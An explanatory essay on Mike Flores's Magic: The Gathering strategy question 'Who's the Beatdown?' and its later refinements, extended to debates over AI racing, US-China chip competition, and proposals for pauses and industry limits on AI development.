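# "Who's the Beatdown?": a Magic: The Gathering strategy question and its use in AI strategy

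## What did Mike Flores argue in 1999?

"Who's the Beatdown?" is a strategy article about the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that Mike Flores published in April 1999. Flores argued that when two similar decks meet, one player has to attack and win quickly while the other has to defend and play for time, and that a player who takes the wrong role loses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Magic professional who now writes about artificial intelligence, later extended the idea and is credited with applying it to AI strategy.

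Flores published "Who's the Beatdown?" on The Dojo, one of the earliest Magic websites. Most of the best players of the site's heyday read it and posted there, according to MTG Wiki's *The Dojo*. Flores also edited the site for a time and played on the professional circuit without much success (his best finish was 17th, in a team event), and the article made his name, according to MTG Wiki's *Mike Flores*. The Library of Leng, an index of the site's surviving pages, dates the article to 13 April 1999. The Dojo went out of business in 2000, but StarCityGames' *Who's The Beatdown?* reprints the full text.

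### The rules the argument needs

Each player brings a deck of at least 60 cards and starts at 20 life. According to the publisher's rulebook (Wizards of the Coast, 2013), a player usually wins by reducing the opponent to 0 life with attacking creatures and spells. A player who has to draw from an empty deck also loses, which matters in one of Flores's examples.

Lands produce mana, the resource used to play other cards, and a player may put down only one land a turn. So a player can normally play a one-mana card on the first turn and a three-mana card on the third. A deck full of attackers that need little mana is strongest in those first few turns. A deck with cards that need a lot of mana, or with ways of drawing extra cards, gets stronger the longer the game lasts.

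A creature's power is the damage it deals when it attacks, and the defending player may block it with their own creatures. Removal is any card that gets rid of a creature. Counterspells, which players call "permission", cancel a spell as the opponent casts it. Card drawing refills the hand. Red decks also have burn, spells such as Lightning Bolt that can be used either as removal or to damage the opposing player.

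A player has card advantage when they have more usable cards than their opponent, and this usually decides long games. If each player spends one card to deal with one of the other's, the player with cards left over will win, provided the game lasts long enough for the opponent to run out.

Players tend to choose attack or defence when they build a deck, and then play it that way against everybody. Flores thought this was the most common serious mistake in tournament Magic. He argued that a player's role depends on the matchup, meaning which two decks are facing each other. If a long game favours one player, the opponent is the beatdown and must win quickly, while the favoured player is the control and must survive the early attack. Misassignment of role means playing the beatdown when one's position calls for control, or the reverse.

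Players have little trouble choosing roles when an obviously fast deck meets an obviously slow one. Flores was writing about matches between similar decks, either two aggressive ones or two defensive ones, where both players expect to take the same role. He argued that unless the decks are true mirror images, one player still has to take the role they did not plan for.

### Al Tran's lost game

Flores's main example is a game that his teammate Al Tran lost at a qualifying tournament in Washington, D.C. It was the deciding third game of the match, with a place in the top eight at stake. Both players had aggressive decks. Tran played Jank, a deck of small white creatures, and his opponent played Sligh, a red deck of low-mana creatures and burn.

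Sligh went first and played Jackal Pup, a one-mana creature. Tran held two copies of Swords to Plowshares, which removes a creature for one mana; two Cursed Scrolls, artifacts that can each deal 2 damage turn after turn once their owner has mana to spare; an Honorable Passage, which prevents the damage from one source; and some land. The hand had no creatures, which might have suggested that Tran should defend rather than attack.

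Tran could have removed the Pup at once but chose not to, and he took 2 damage from its first attack. The opponent added a second Pup, and Tran left that one alone too, waiting until he could use a Scroll or draw a Lightning Bolt. On his second turn he played a Scroll, which left him one land to use. The opponent played Ball Lightning on their third turn, and Tran had to use a Swords on it. He got the game under control over the next few turns, but then lost to burn.

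When a player uses Swords to Plowshares on a creature, the creature's controller gains life equal to its power, according to Gatherer's *Swords to Plowshares*, the entry in the official card database. Jackal Pup has 2 power, and whenever it is dealt damage, it deals that much damage to its own controller, according to Scryfall's *Jackal Pup*. Using Swords on a Pup therefore gives the opponent 2 life, while shooting it with a Scroll makes the opponent lose 2. That is a difference of 4 life for each Pup, so waiting looks like good value to a player who is trying to bring the opponent's life down to zero.

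Tran's play was good value for a beatdown player, but he was not the beatdown in this matchup. Removing both Pups immediately would have given his opponent 4 life. By waiting, Tran took at least 8 damage from them before he could contain them. He then used Swords on Ball Lightning, which has 6 power, and so gave his opponent more life than he had tried to save. Ball Lightning was also an odd target. Scryfall's *Ball Lightning* shows that it can attack on the turn it arrives and that its owner must sacrifice it at the end of that turn, so Tran gave his opponent 6 life to remove a creature that was about to leave anyway.

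Flores would have used the two Swords on the Pups and Honorable Passage on Ball Lightning, and entered the middle of the game at 20 life. By comparison, Tran had at least 8 less life and had given his opponent 2 more. This relies partly on hindsight, since Flores knew that Ball Lightning was coming, but most of the difference came from the Pups, which were on the table from the start.

Jank was an aggressive deck, but it had to defend here because Sligh was much faster and would win a straight race. Tran couldn't count on winning a long game either, because Sligh also had Cursed Scrolls and had more Bolts than he did. He could, however, use Jank's removal on the early creatures, reach the middle of the game with a healthy life total, and then take over with Scrolls and his better creatures. On that plan, the opponent's life total hardly matters for a while, since Tran will have plenty of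 turns to reduce it, but he must protect his own to survive the burn spells at the end. In *The Limit of Interactivity* (2005), Flores still attributed the loss to Tran's failure to take the control role.

### One role misread, one read correctly

Flores saw the opposite mistake in a match he played at the same tournament. He was playing High Tide, a deck that generates a very large amount of mana in a single turn and wins on that turn. His opponent was playing CounterSliver, which uses counterspells to protect creatures called Slivers. Flores considered this matchup normally dangerous for him. Both decks had plenty of counterspells, and the CounterSliver player thought he was the control player.

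Flores's opponent played one Crystalline Sliver on his second turn and the enchantment Worship two turns later. Worship prevents damage from taking its owner's last point of life as long as that player has a creature, and opposing spells cannot target a Crystalline Sliver. Together, the two cards are a strong defence against a deck that wins by damage. Flores won with Stroke of Genius, which makes a player draw more cards the more mana the caster uses. A player who has to draw from an empty deck loses at any life total. Casting Worship had also used up the opponent's mana, so he could not cast a counterspell when he needed one.

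Flores conceded that his opponent may have misjudged his deck, since Flores had won the first game with a creature and shown few of his other cards, but he did not think this changed anything. His deck had at least as many counterspells as CounterSliver. It also had card drawing instead of creatures, and instead of ordinary two-colour lands it had Thawing Glaciers, a land that fetches other lands and so guarantees one to play each turn. Flores reasoned that he would always win a long game, so his opponent had to kill him early by attacking every turn with several good-sized Slivers and keeping mana free to counter whatever might stop them. A single Sliver gave Flores many turns to draw cards.

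Flores took his example of a player who got it right from the top eight of the 1998 US Nationals, where Dave Price faced a player named Pacifico and both played Sligh. Their decks looked nearly the same, and both contained Jackal Pup and Ball Lightning. Those two creatures were Price's only real attackers, and the rest of his deck leaned towards removal and utility. He had more Cursed Scrolls than Pacifico, plus Fireslinger and Hammer of Bogardan, which can both deal damage repeatedly. Pacifico had three Scrolls and neither of the other two cards, and used the space for four more kinds of attacking creature.

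Price, nicknamed the King of Red, was used to attacking, but in one game he did little except play lands and Scrolls. He blocked or burned Pacifico's creatures, used the Scrolls to keep the table clear, gained a little card advantage and won from there. Flores says only that Price "might not have won" a race, which is about as much as one match can support. The reasoning is sound enough, because if two players ignore each other and attack, the deck with more attackers should win first.

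### Three tests, and a deck that fails its own role

From these games Flores drew three questions for a player who faces a similar deck:

1. Who has more damage? That player usually has to be the beatdown.
2. Who has more removal? That player usually has to be the control.
3. Who has more permission and card drawing? That player almost always has to be the control.

All three questions compare one deck with the other, so a deck with eight removal spells is the control against a deck with four but may be the beatdown against a deck with sixteen. The first two questions have clear answers for Price and Pacifico, and the third has a clear answer for Flores's own match.

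The tests fit Tran's match less neatly. Sligh had more damage, which makes it the beatdown, but many of its damage spells were Bolts, which also count as removal, so a player who only counted cards could get two different answers. Flores settles the matchup by speed and by asking how Jank could win, neither of which is on the list. Matches like this justify the list's hedges ("usually", "almost always"). The tests work best as a quick way to start working out which player a long game favours, a question Mowshowitz later treated under the name of inevitability.

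The article's last example matches Sligh against Suicide Black, a deck that gives up its player's life points for speed. Its cards, such as Carnophage and Sarcomancy, are very powerful for the mana they require, but they can hurt their owner. Against an opponent who does nothing, Suicide Black can win on the second or third turn, while Sligh needs about four turns. Suicide Black has more damage and Sligh has more removal, so Suicide Black must be the beatdown and Sligh the control.

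Yet Sligh, in Flores's experience, invariably won. Suicide Black's own cards make its player lose life, and Sligh has so much burn that Suicide Black cannot safely play many of its best attackers. It can also hardly ever cast Hatred, a spell that converts its owner's life into extra power for one creature, because if Sligh responds by killing the creature with Incinerate, the life is lost for nothing. Unable to attack, Suicide Black has to defend, which it does very poorly, so its player can know which role the matchup demands and still be unable to play it.

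Changing the deck helped. Between the games of a match, players may swap in cards from a sideboard, a reserve of up to 15 cards. Suicide Black players took out many of the cards that damaged their owner and added removal and life gain. The deck could then play the control role tolerably well, and Flores rated its chances as much improved, "if not great".

Flores states his maxim, "Misassignment of Role = Game Loss", in the middle of this example. The placement is a little odd, since the Suicide Black player has not misread anything. The maxim evidently covers a player who is forced into the wrong role as well as one who chooses it by mistake. Tran needed to rethink the hand he had, whereas the Suicide Black player needed different cards.

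Flores's maxim that taking the wrong role equals losing the game is best read as a strong rule of thumb for games against a competent opponent. It can't be literally true, because if both players take the wrong role, one of them still wins. Flores supports it with a handful of matchups that he picked himself, and he doesn't count how often a player in the wrong role wins anyway. The maxim also applies more narrowly than its wording suggests, since the article deals with similar decks that are not exact mirrors.

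Flores's maxim that the wrong role loses does not imply that the right role wins. *Role Assignment*, a 2015 lesson on the website of the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, states that a correct answer to Flores's question does not guarantee victory, while a wrong answer, or a failure to ask, leads to a quick defeat. A loss is therefore poor evidence that a player chose the wrong role, since a player can read the matchup correctly, play the role well and still lose to an opponent who draws better cards.

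## How does a player know whom a long game favours?

Flores's three tests give only indirect evidence of who would win a long game. Zvi Mowshowitz asked about the long game directly in a sequel, "Who's the Beatdown II: Multitasking", which introduced the term "inevitability". In *Eight Core Principles Of “Who’s The Beatdown?”*, Flores (2012) credits Mowshowitz with the term and considers the idea implicit in his own "Who's the Beatdown?".

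Mowshowitz, as Flores quotes him, says a player has inevitability if "from the current position they will win a long game", and has it in a matchup if they have it on turn 1. A player can therefore start with inevitability and lose it, and Flores points out that choices made as early as the first turn can cause this. He describes a control player who leaves two early attackers alone, hoping to destroy both with one card later, and takes about 12 damage that lower-mana spells in hand would have prevented. This leaves the player at 8 life, and they may no longer win the long game their deck was built for.

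### Finding the player with inevitability

*What are you waiting for?*, a Wizards of the Coast lesson for newer players, offers a thought experiment in which both players can draw 30 cards and have 100 free mana every turn for the rest of the game. The player whose cards are more powerful and have higher mana costs would usually win. However, a deck with enough burn to deal 20 damage might win first, and a player who had used up more of their deck might run out of cards.

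Under the lesson's strict standard, a deck with plenty of card advantage still lacks inevitability unless its late-game plan almost always beats the opponent's. In *Pondering Inevitability and Its Effects*, Josh Silvestri says a deck has inevitability if it becomes more likely to win as the game goes on. His definition is more useful for choosing a role, because a player who would win 60% of long games and 40% of short ones should play for a long game, even though they might still lose.

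Silvestri finds the answer by working out what each deck has to do to win and whether the other deck can stop it. One of his examples is Life against The Rock. Life is a combo deck, meaning it wins by assembling a particular combination of cards, which in this case gains about a million life. The Rock usually can't prevent this or win before it happens, but it can use Cranial Extraction repeatedly to take cards out of Life's deck, until Life has no way to win and eventually no cards to draw. The Rock therefore has inevitability, and Life must win before it loses the cards it needs to do so.

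A player with inevitability only has to survive, so their deck needs very few cards that win the game. Wizards of the Coast gives the example of Ivan Floch, who won Pro Tour Magic 2015 with a deck that had no creatures. He drew cards, gained life and used a single Elixir of Immortality to recycle the cards he had already played. Some opponents ran out of cards, but most conceded once they saw that they would eventually lose. No card gives a player inevitability against every opponent, since an opponent may have an even stronger plan for the late game.

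### Surviving long enough to use it

In an invented game, the defender goes first, both players start at 20 life, and the attacker deals 4 damage a turn from turn 2. On turn 7 the defender would play a card that stops all further attacks and slowly wins the game, so a long game favours the defender. But the attacks on turns 2 to 6 deal 20 damage, so the defender dies on turn 6, before playing the card.

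Inevitability helps a player only if they survive long enough to use it. If the defender uses removal early and halves the damage, the same five attacks deal 10, and the defender reaches turn 7 with 10 life and wins the long game.

If removal had cut the damage only to 3 a turn, the defender would still have reached turn 7, with 5 life left. But if the attacker's deck also holds burn spells that deal 6 damage in total, a defender with 5 life will eventually lose to them, while one with 10 life will not. Within the same matchup, the defender's early plays decide whether they keep the inevitability they started with.

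The attacker can also delay the opponent. At 3 damage a turn, the attacker needs seven attacks and so must delay the decisive card by two turns. Silvestri describes a real matchup where Goblins, a deck of attacking creatures, is too slow to beat a combo deck called Desire in a straight race. The Goblins player has to make the opponent discard cards and interfere with their mana to give the attack time to finish. Silvestri also warns that having inevitability does not make a player the favourite.

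### What Flores changed in 2012

By 2012 Flores was sorting all decks, not only similar ones, into beatdown and control, and he stressed that a deck's role changes with its opponent. One of his examples is Spirits, a deck of small flying creatures and counterspells that many players would assume is the control. Against Wolf Run, which builds up mana for enormous creatures called Titans, Spirits has to attack because the Titans will win a long game. Wolf Run becomes the beatdown against a blue-black control deck that can deal with several Titans in a row. Spirits becomes the control against Delver, another blue deck, with attackers that need little mana.

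Flores also thought that going first should affect a player's role. The player who goes second gets an extra card, because the first player skips their first draw. When two red decks meet, the player who goes first has more reason to attack, while the other is freer to spend mana on preventing damage.

Flores's 1999 article left out true mirror matches, but Feldman's *Taking “Who’s The Beatdown” Two Steps Further* extends the theory even to identical decks with identical draws. If both players attack as fast as they can, whoever went first will probably win. The player who went second draws an extra card, which is most likely to matter if both players run out of cards, so Feldman advises that player to trade creatures and slow the game down.

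Flores also withdrew the "almost always" from his third test, on counterspells and card drawing, because a Delver deck may have more card drawing than a slower opponent and may use its counterspells to protect an early lead. Countering the opponent's only blocker, for example, helps an attack.

A player can also gain by hiding their role, as Flores did with his High Tide deck in 1999. In *Parliament of Beatdown*, Flores gives a smaller example. A player with a slow, multicoloured deck called Gifts Ungiven goes first and can play either a Forest or a Swamp. Flores recommends the Swamp, because an opponent with a deck of small white creatures may then expect Black Hand, a black deck with a good early blocker. The white player's best opening against Black Hand is a flying creature with 1 power, but against Gifts it is a ground creature with 2 power. Playing the Swamp might therefore save the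 Gifts player a few points of damage. Flores admits that most opponents will make the same play either way, but the bluff has no downside. It often won't work in the final rounds of a tournament, since players may have seen each other's decklists.

His largest revision was to accept that one deck can be both the beatdown and the control, which he said he had not realised in 1999. He used this to explain one kind of terrible matchup, such as a deck of small creatures against Caleb Durward's blue-black deck, which was nearly all removal. The creature player is supposed to be the beatdown, but their creatures keep dying, and they have no cards for playing the control. Durward can then play a threat and eventually win with it, because the opponent has no creatures left to attack it.

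Suicide Black had the same trouble against Sligh in 1999, and changing cards between games helped. In 2012 Patrick Chapin's control deck was struggling against Humans, a fast creature deck, because his plan of clearing the table on turn 4 was too slow. Flores suggested a more drastic change: using the sideboard to turn the deck into one that could put a huge creature into play on turn 4. This would have reversed the roles and made Chapin the beatdown. Chapin didn't adopt the idea, so the example doesn't show whether it would have worked.

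### Do roles belong to matchups or to situations?

Some Magic writers thought Flores's question put too much weight on the decks. In CoolStuffInc's *Revisiting Who's the Beatdown?*, Chingsung Chang argues that Magic is about situations, and that matchups matter only through the situations they create. Chang separates the initiative a deck has in a matchup from the initiative a player has at a given moment, which depends on the cards on the table, the available mana and the ability to counter spells. In Chang's example, the red player is the beatdown in the matchup, but the blue-white player is dictating the game, because red has attacked early but has only one creature, while blue-white has a wall to block it and a hand full of answers.

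This is a useful description of who is ahead, but it doesn't show a change of role. The red player still has to attack, because waiting would only give the opponent time to use a better hand.

Verhey gives a more convincing case in *Reassigning Your Role*. A player with Faeries, a blue deck, has stabilised at 2 life against a red deck and has enough counterspells to stay in control. The Faeries player would normally sit back, but the opponent has already shown Sudden Shock, a 2-damage burn spell that counterspells cannot stop in practice. Every extra turn gives the opponent another chance to draw it, so the Faeries player must switch to attacking. Verhey concludes that roles come from needs and situations within the game, and that players should keep reassessing them.

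Mowshowitz's definition allows for this. Faeries may have had inevitability on turn 1, but from the current position a long game favours the red player. In *The Strategic Moment*, Sullivan similarly distinguishes a player's role, which depends on how the two decks compare, from the moment, which is the current state of the game. A player plans for the role before the match, then has to adjust to what happens.

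Feldman gives an example in which a player must consider both the matchup and the cards on the table. Zoo, a fast creature deck, is normally the beatdown against a slow control deck called U/G Tron. Occasionally the Tron player gets a giant creature into play on turn 3, and Zoo will lose if it keeps attacking, as the matchup alone would suggest. The Zoo player should use every available blocker and burn spell to kill the giant, and then go back to attacking, since Tron still has the better late game. A player who looked only at the table might keep defending for too long.

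Verhey also describes a matchup between Faeries and Reveillark, a blue-white creature deck, in which each deck can play either role. After more than a year of playing both sides, Verhey concluded that Faeries usually wins when its player copies whichever role the opponent chooses, because Faeries is better at both. Reveillark's chances improve when the Faeries player takes the opposite role, and the Reveillark player can also narrow the gap by using the sideboard to specialise in one role. Copying the opponent's role goes against Flores's advice that one player should attack while the other defends. Verhey's conclusion rests on one player's experience, without win rates, but it fits the later view that a single deck can hold both roles.

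### Are two roles enough?

Feldman proposed replacing Flores's three tests with the single question "Will you win a race?" The player who would win the race is the beatdown. Asking who has inevitability gives the same answer when one player is faster and the other has the better late game, as in the invented example. The two questions give different answers when one player would win both the race and the long game. That player holds both roles, and the opponent is in the kind of matchup Flores called terrible. Sullivan allows for such cases, saying that at most one player has each role but the same player may have both. He adds that occasionally neither player has a particular role, as when an attacking deck and a combo deck affect each other so little that both players are simply racing.

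In *The Limit of Interactivity* (2005), Flores had himself tried a different division, sorting decks into interactive ones, which gain an advantage by answering the opponent's cards, and non-interactive ones, which try to win regardless of what the opponent does. He compared two red attacking decks, Red Deck Wins and Goblins. Goblins is far more powerful and mostly develops its own plan. Red Deck Wins has weaker cards but uses them to kill creatures and attack the opponent's mana. It beats Goblins by using a burn spell that needs little mana on a Goblin Piledriver that could have dealt 22 damage.

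The division shows that a control player must interfere with the opponent's plan soon enough to survive. Flores gave the example of Windswept Heath, a land that its owner can exchange for another before Red Deck Wins can destroy it, so part of that deck's plan stops working. He also argued that disruption has to come with enough speed, or a powerful opponent will have time to recover.

But neither player can tell from the 2005 division whether to attack or wait. Feldman showed that the original roles still apply to combo decks if "beatdown" means the aggressor, whether or not that player attacks with creatures. For example, the combo deck Tooth and Nail should race against a slow control deck, but it should destroy lands and disrupt the opponent against another combo deck that is usually a full turn faster. Flores went back to two roles in 2012, and he had used them even in his 2005 article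 to conclude that it is "generally better to be the control".

Flores gave a reason for this preference in *Parliament of Beatdown*. The beatdown usually has fewer resources and must watch both life totals, so its mistakes matter more, while a control player can make several small mistakes and still win. That makes control a more comfortable role, but players can't choose it for that reason because, as Sullivan points out, wanting to play a role doesn't give a deck the means to do it.

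The two-role model works least well with more than two players. John A. Liu, in *Who's The Beatdown In Multiplayer?*, adds a third role, the Scavenger, who builds up a defence, avoids attention and attacks after the others have exhausted themselves. With three opponents, a player faces a combined 60 life and three enemy turns for each of their own. An attacker who uses cards on one opponent lets the other two build up, and a control player must spread the same number of answers over three decks. Liu illustrates the role with a made-up four-player game, so he hasn't shown how often scavenging succeeds. He says the other players will eventually notice the Scavenger, who must then be ready to change roles.

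## Who must force the pace in AI, and who gains from delay?

Mowshowitz is credited with applying Flores's question to AI, but it is unclear where he did so or which side he called the beatdown. The roles have to be inferred from what he and others have argued about who gains from delay.

In an August 2026 interview, summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz imagined an offer made in 2020 to use only AI models three months behind the best ones, in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe. He thinks anyone should accept, because they would get the same future three months later. The offer is bad only for someone who thinks progress is so explosive that every few months matter enormously, and Mowshowitz argues that this belief is itself the case for caution.

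Everyone waits equally in that example. Most real disputes are about delays that would help one side more than another, so it matters who would win a long game.

### The United States and China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive by the end of the decade and would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to build it quickly, protect its labs from spies and keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety.

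The blogger Scott Alexander was less worried about losing the race. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he treated computing power as America's main advantage and described China as a fast follower that stays a little behind the leading models and competes on applying AI. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same.

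If they do, the United States will still have five times as many chips as China in ten years. A long game then favours the United States, which has no need to hurry, and China is the beatdown, the player who must win early. But following a short distance behind is an odd plan for a player in that role.

Waiting makes more sense for China if it expects to gain ground on the United States. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor to Beijing who found "quiet confidence" among scientists and investors that the United States could not stop China's rise. The visitor also described national plans to build data centres and produce chips at home. If those plans work, delay favours China, and the United States has to win before Chinese chip production catches up. The confidence of people who invest in Chinese technology is weak evidence that the plans will work.

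The roles may depend on whether China builds a chip industry that can match the West's before AI can do most AI research. If the AI comes first, the country with more chips can run more artificial researchers, and its lead may grow until nobody can catch it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not.

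In Magic, the question of who wins a long game usually has one answer. In AI, the answer may depend on the length of the contest, with the United States favoured over three years and China over fifteen. An American who expects a short contest can therefore be somewhat cautious, while one who expects a long contest should press the advantage now. Aschenbrenner expected a short contest but still wanted to press the American advantage, because he feared that China would steal the labs' work and eliminate the lead.

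Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips, in an attempt to change who gains from delay. The AI Futures Project says that Chinese buyers still obtained many of these chips through legal loopholes and smuggling. It adds that the White House could tighten the controls further once it takes the possibility of an AI arms race more seriously.

Tighter chip export controls would slow China, the follower, and give the United States more time to be careful, which would move the United States towards the control role for the next few years. Over a longer period they might have the opposite effect, since Chinese labs that can't get foreign chips would have more reason to pay for domestic ones.

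Mowshowitz wants the United States to protect this advantage even though he dislikes the race. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), he accused the American government of losing the race in the name of winning it, and said that a government that puts winning first should at least try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a "bizarre pair of claims" and an example of a common mistake among people who worry about AI safety. Mowshowitz's advice is consistent if it applies only to a government that has already chosen to race, but a reader could easily take it as support for racing.

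Alexander mainly argued that safety rules hardly affect the race. He estimated that they would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, including delay and extra staff. A critic quoted on Strange Loop Canon objected that safety work also causes "coordination friction", which slows down the whole organisation, but Alexander answered that his figure already covered this. If a 1% cost meant 1% less effective computing power, an American lead of 5 to 1 would fall to 4.95 to 1. Even a 10% cost would leave it at 4.5 to 1. Alexander thinks Americans who fear safety rules are making a similar mistake to Al Tran, who worried about giving his opponent 4 life in a game where the opponent's life total hardly mattered. But this calculation is reassuring only if chips decide the race, and a 10% slowdown would matter between two labs a few weeks apart.

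It is also hard to say what winning would mean. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, objects to the word "race" because the competition has no clear finish line. A Magic player loses at 0 life, but one country could have the best AI models while the other has more robots and factories that use AI. Unless superintelligence decides the competition, it may never end, and then neither country has inevitability in Mowshowitz's sense.

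### Safety advocates and AI developers

The contest between people who want to slow AI down and the companies that build it also depends on timing. Delay helps the safety advocates if safety research and law gain on AI capabilities, but hurts them if the developers' money and political influence grow faster.

Delaying AI development gives researchers and legislators more time, but delaying legislation helps developers. At the current pace of development, a long political fight favours the developers, because the systems may arrive before the laws do. Safety advocates are therefore the beatdown in politics, because they must win restrictions early. If they succeed, they can play the control from then on.

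Developers can use the contest with China to resist those restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against safety regulation. A pause in training would not stop this kind of lobbying. In Magic, both players get a turn and may play a land, but a pause in AI could stop one kind of growth while others continue.

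Some people doubt that slower development helps safety. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace lists their reasons, although she favours taking a slowdown seriously. Fast work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. Safety research might also be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, in which case the best plan could be to get as close as possible to building one and then stop.

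Mowshowitz gave his own version of the case for speed in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. In this version, a close race between labs is very harmful, so it might help if one responsible lab had a large lead and could use it to work on safety. He thought this argument was legitimate but did not accept its conclusion. He also thought people could not claim both that safety research must wait for better models and that it was already going well.

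### Building up a lead and spending it

Alexander revived the argument for a responsible leader in autumn 2026 with *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a lab that takes the danger seriously should stop even if its rivals carry on. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants to keep Plan C available, in which the more careful companies get ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before a less careful rival would overtake them.

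Under Plan C, a lab plays the beatdown first and then switches to control. This can also speed up its rivals, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful lab would build a dangerous model in 21 months and a reckless one would do so in 24, which leaves three months for safety work on the finished model. If the careful lab races, it finishes in 12 months and its rival, which copies some of its methods, finishes in 18. Racing doubles the lead to six months, but the reckless lab's model also arrives six months sooner. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if three extra months of safety work on the finished model are worth more than six months of everything else, including research on weaker models and negotiations over a pause.

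In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He called this Alexander's strongest point. But he expected that reasonable calls for labs to stop would, on balance, help even Plan C, and he thought a company needed a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

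Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was harsher in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared Plan C with openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI and concluded that they amount to the same plan. In both, the people who consider themselves the good side accelerate now to have time to do good things later. Any difference would have to show up when they reach the front, and until then an outsider can't easily tell whether a lab intends to use up its lead on safety or keep it.

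The same problem affects delays that one side imposes on another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Mowshowitz doubted that a few months of sabotage would achieve much. This is compatible with his enthusiasm for staying three months behind, because that offer came with a guarantee of lower risk, which sabotage lacks.

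Delay helps only if someone uses the time, just as a control player who survives until turn 7 still needs a card to play then. Mowshowitz argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that a government can't suddenly spend billions on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and expect results, because the work needs trained people, ideas and computing power that aren't available on demand. He likewise argued that people should work out the mechanisms of a pause years before they need it, since governments in a crisis turn to plans that already exist.

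### When both players can lose

A game of Magic nearly always has a winner, so whatever hurts one player helps the other. In an AI race, the first player to finish might build something that kills both of them. Grace argues that going fast may therefore be a bad idea even for a player who cares only about themselves.

Those who favor racing reply that losing would be just as bad. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We're all in this together* wrote that "whoever loses, loses it all". On this view, advanced AI may be controllable, and a country that holds back could end up at the mercy of one that didn't.

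Some made-up numbers illustrate where the two sides disagree. Winning is worth 100 to a player and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the player races, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 50% chance of winning. If the player holds back, those chances fall to 10% and 20%. When coming second is worth 50, racing has an expected value of 0.6 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 45, and the other results are calculated the same way.

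| Assumption | Race | Hold back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coming second is worth 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Coming second is worth 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Coming second is worth 50, but holding back doesn't lower the risk | 45 | 36 |

A selfish player should hold back in the first case and race in the second, so the choice depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. The third case is harder for Grace's side because it applies even to a player who doesn't fear the rival. If the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a player who stops alone gives up the chance of winning and gets little safety in return.

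Winning might not be worth 100 either. In *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz described the choice as between two frightening outcomes. If one group gets far ahead, a few people hold enormous power. If nobody does, competition pushes everyone to hand more decisions to AI, until people can no longer compete. He thinks many people choose the danger they understand less well simply because they understand the other one.

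### Can the players agree to slow down?

Two Magic players can agree to a draw, but they can't agree to slow the game down. AI developers might be able to agree to slow down, which would help with the third case in the table because each developer's restraint would depend on the other's.

OpenAI's leaders proposed something like this in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control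 of the future*, Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they were proposing to control the pace of development rather than stop it.

Who gains from a limit depends on its form. A ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up while the leader prepares its safeguards, whereas a halt to all training preserves the current ranking. A leader that feared a long game would not normally offer a ceiling unless it worried more about the AI than about its rivals, or expected to pass each safety test before they did.

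The choice of measure also matters, because a lab might find a way to make its models more capable without changing their perplexity much. That lab could stay under the ceiling and still pull ahead, and the agreement would mainly slow the labs that respected its purpose.

Mowshowitz would restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. He argued in August that delaying public releases might not slow the labs down at all, and would widen the gap between what they use privately and what everyone else can see. He suggested an antitrust waiver as an easy first step, so that American labs could discuss safety agreements, followed by similar talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what he thinks legislation should include. An American law could bind American labs that refuse to act voluntarily,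 but binding Chinese labs would require a treaty.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that China might accept a verified pause today because it is behind the United States, but would catch up during the pause unless the agreement covered chip factories and chipmaking research as well as AI models. The two countries could then resume the race with their roles reversed.

A lab can also pause first and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company pause its work on more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if the pause doesn't persuade others to join. This limits what the company can lose. Alexander's position is closer to Irving's than the argument over SURA suggests. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a pause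 by everyone and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

Irving admits that a conditional pause is also difficult, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals were responding. This gets harder with more players. A lab with five rivals instead of one must also decide how many can refuse to pause before it resumes training. Any lab that refuses gains ground while the others hold back, like Liu's Scavenger.
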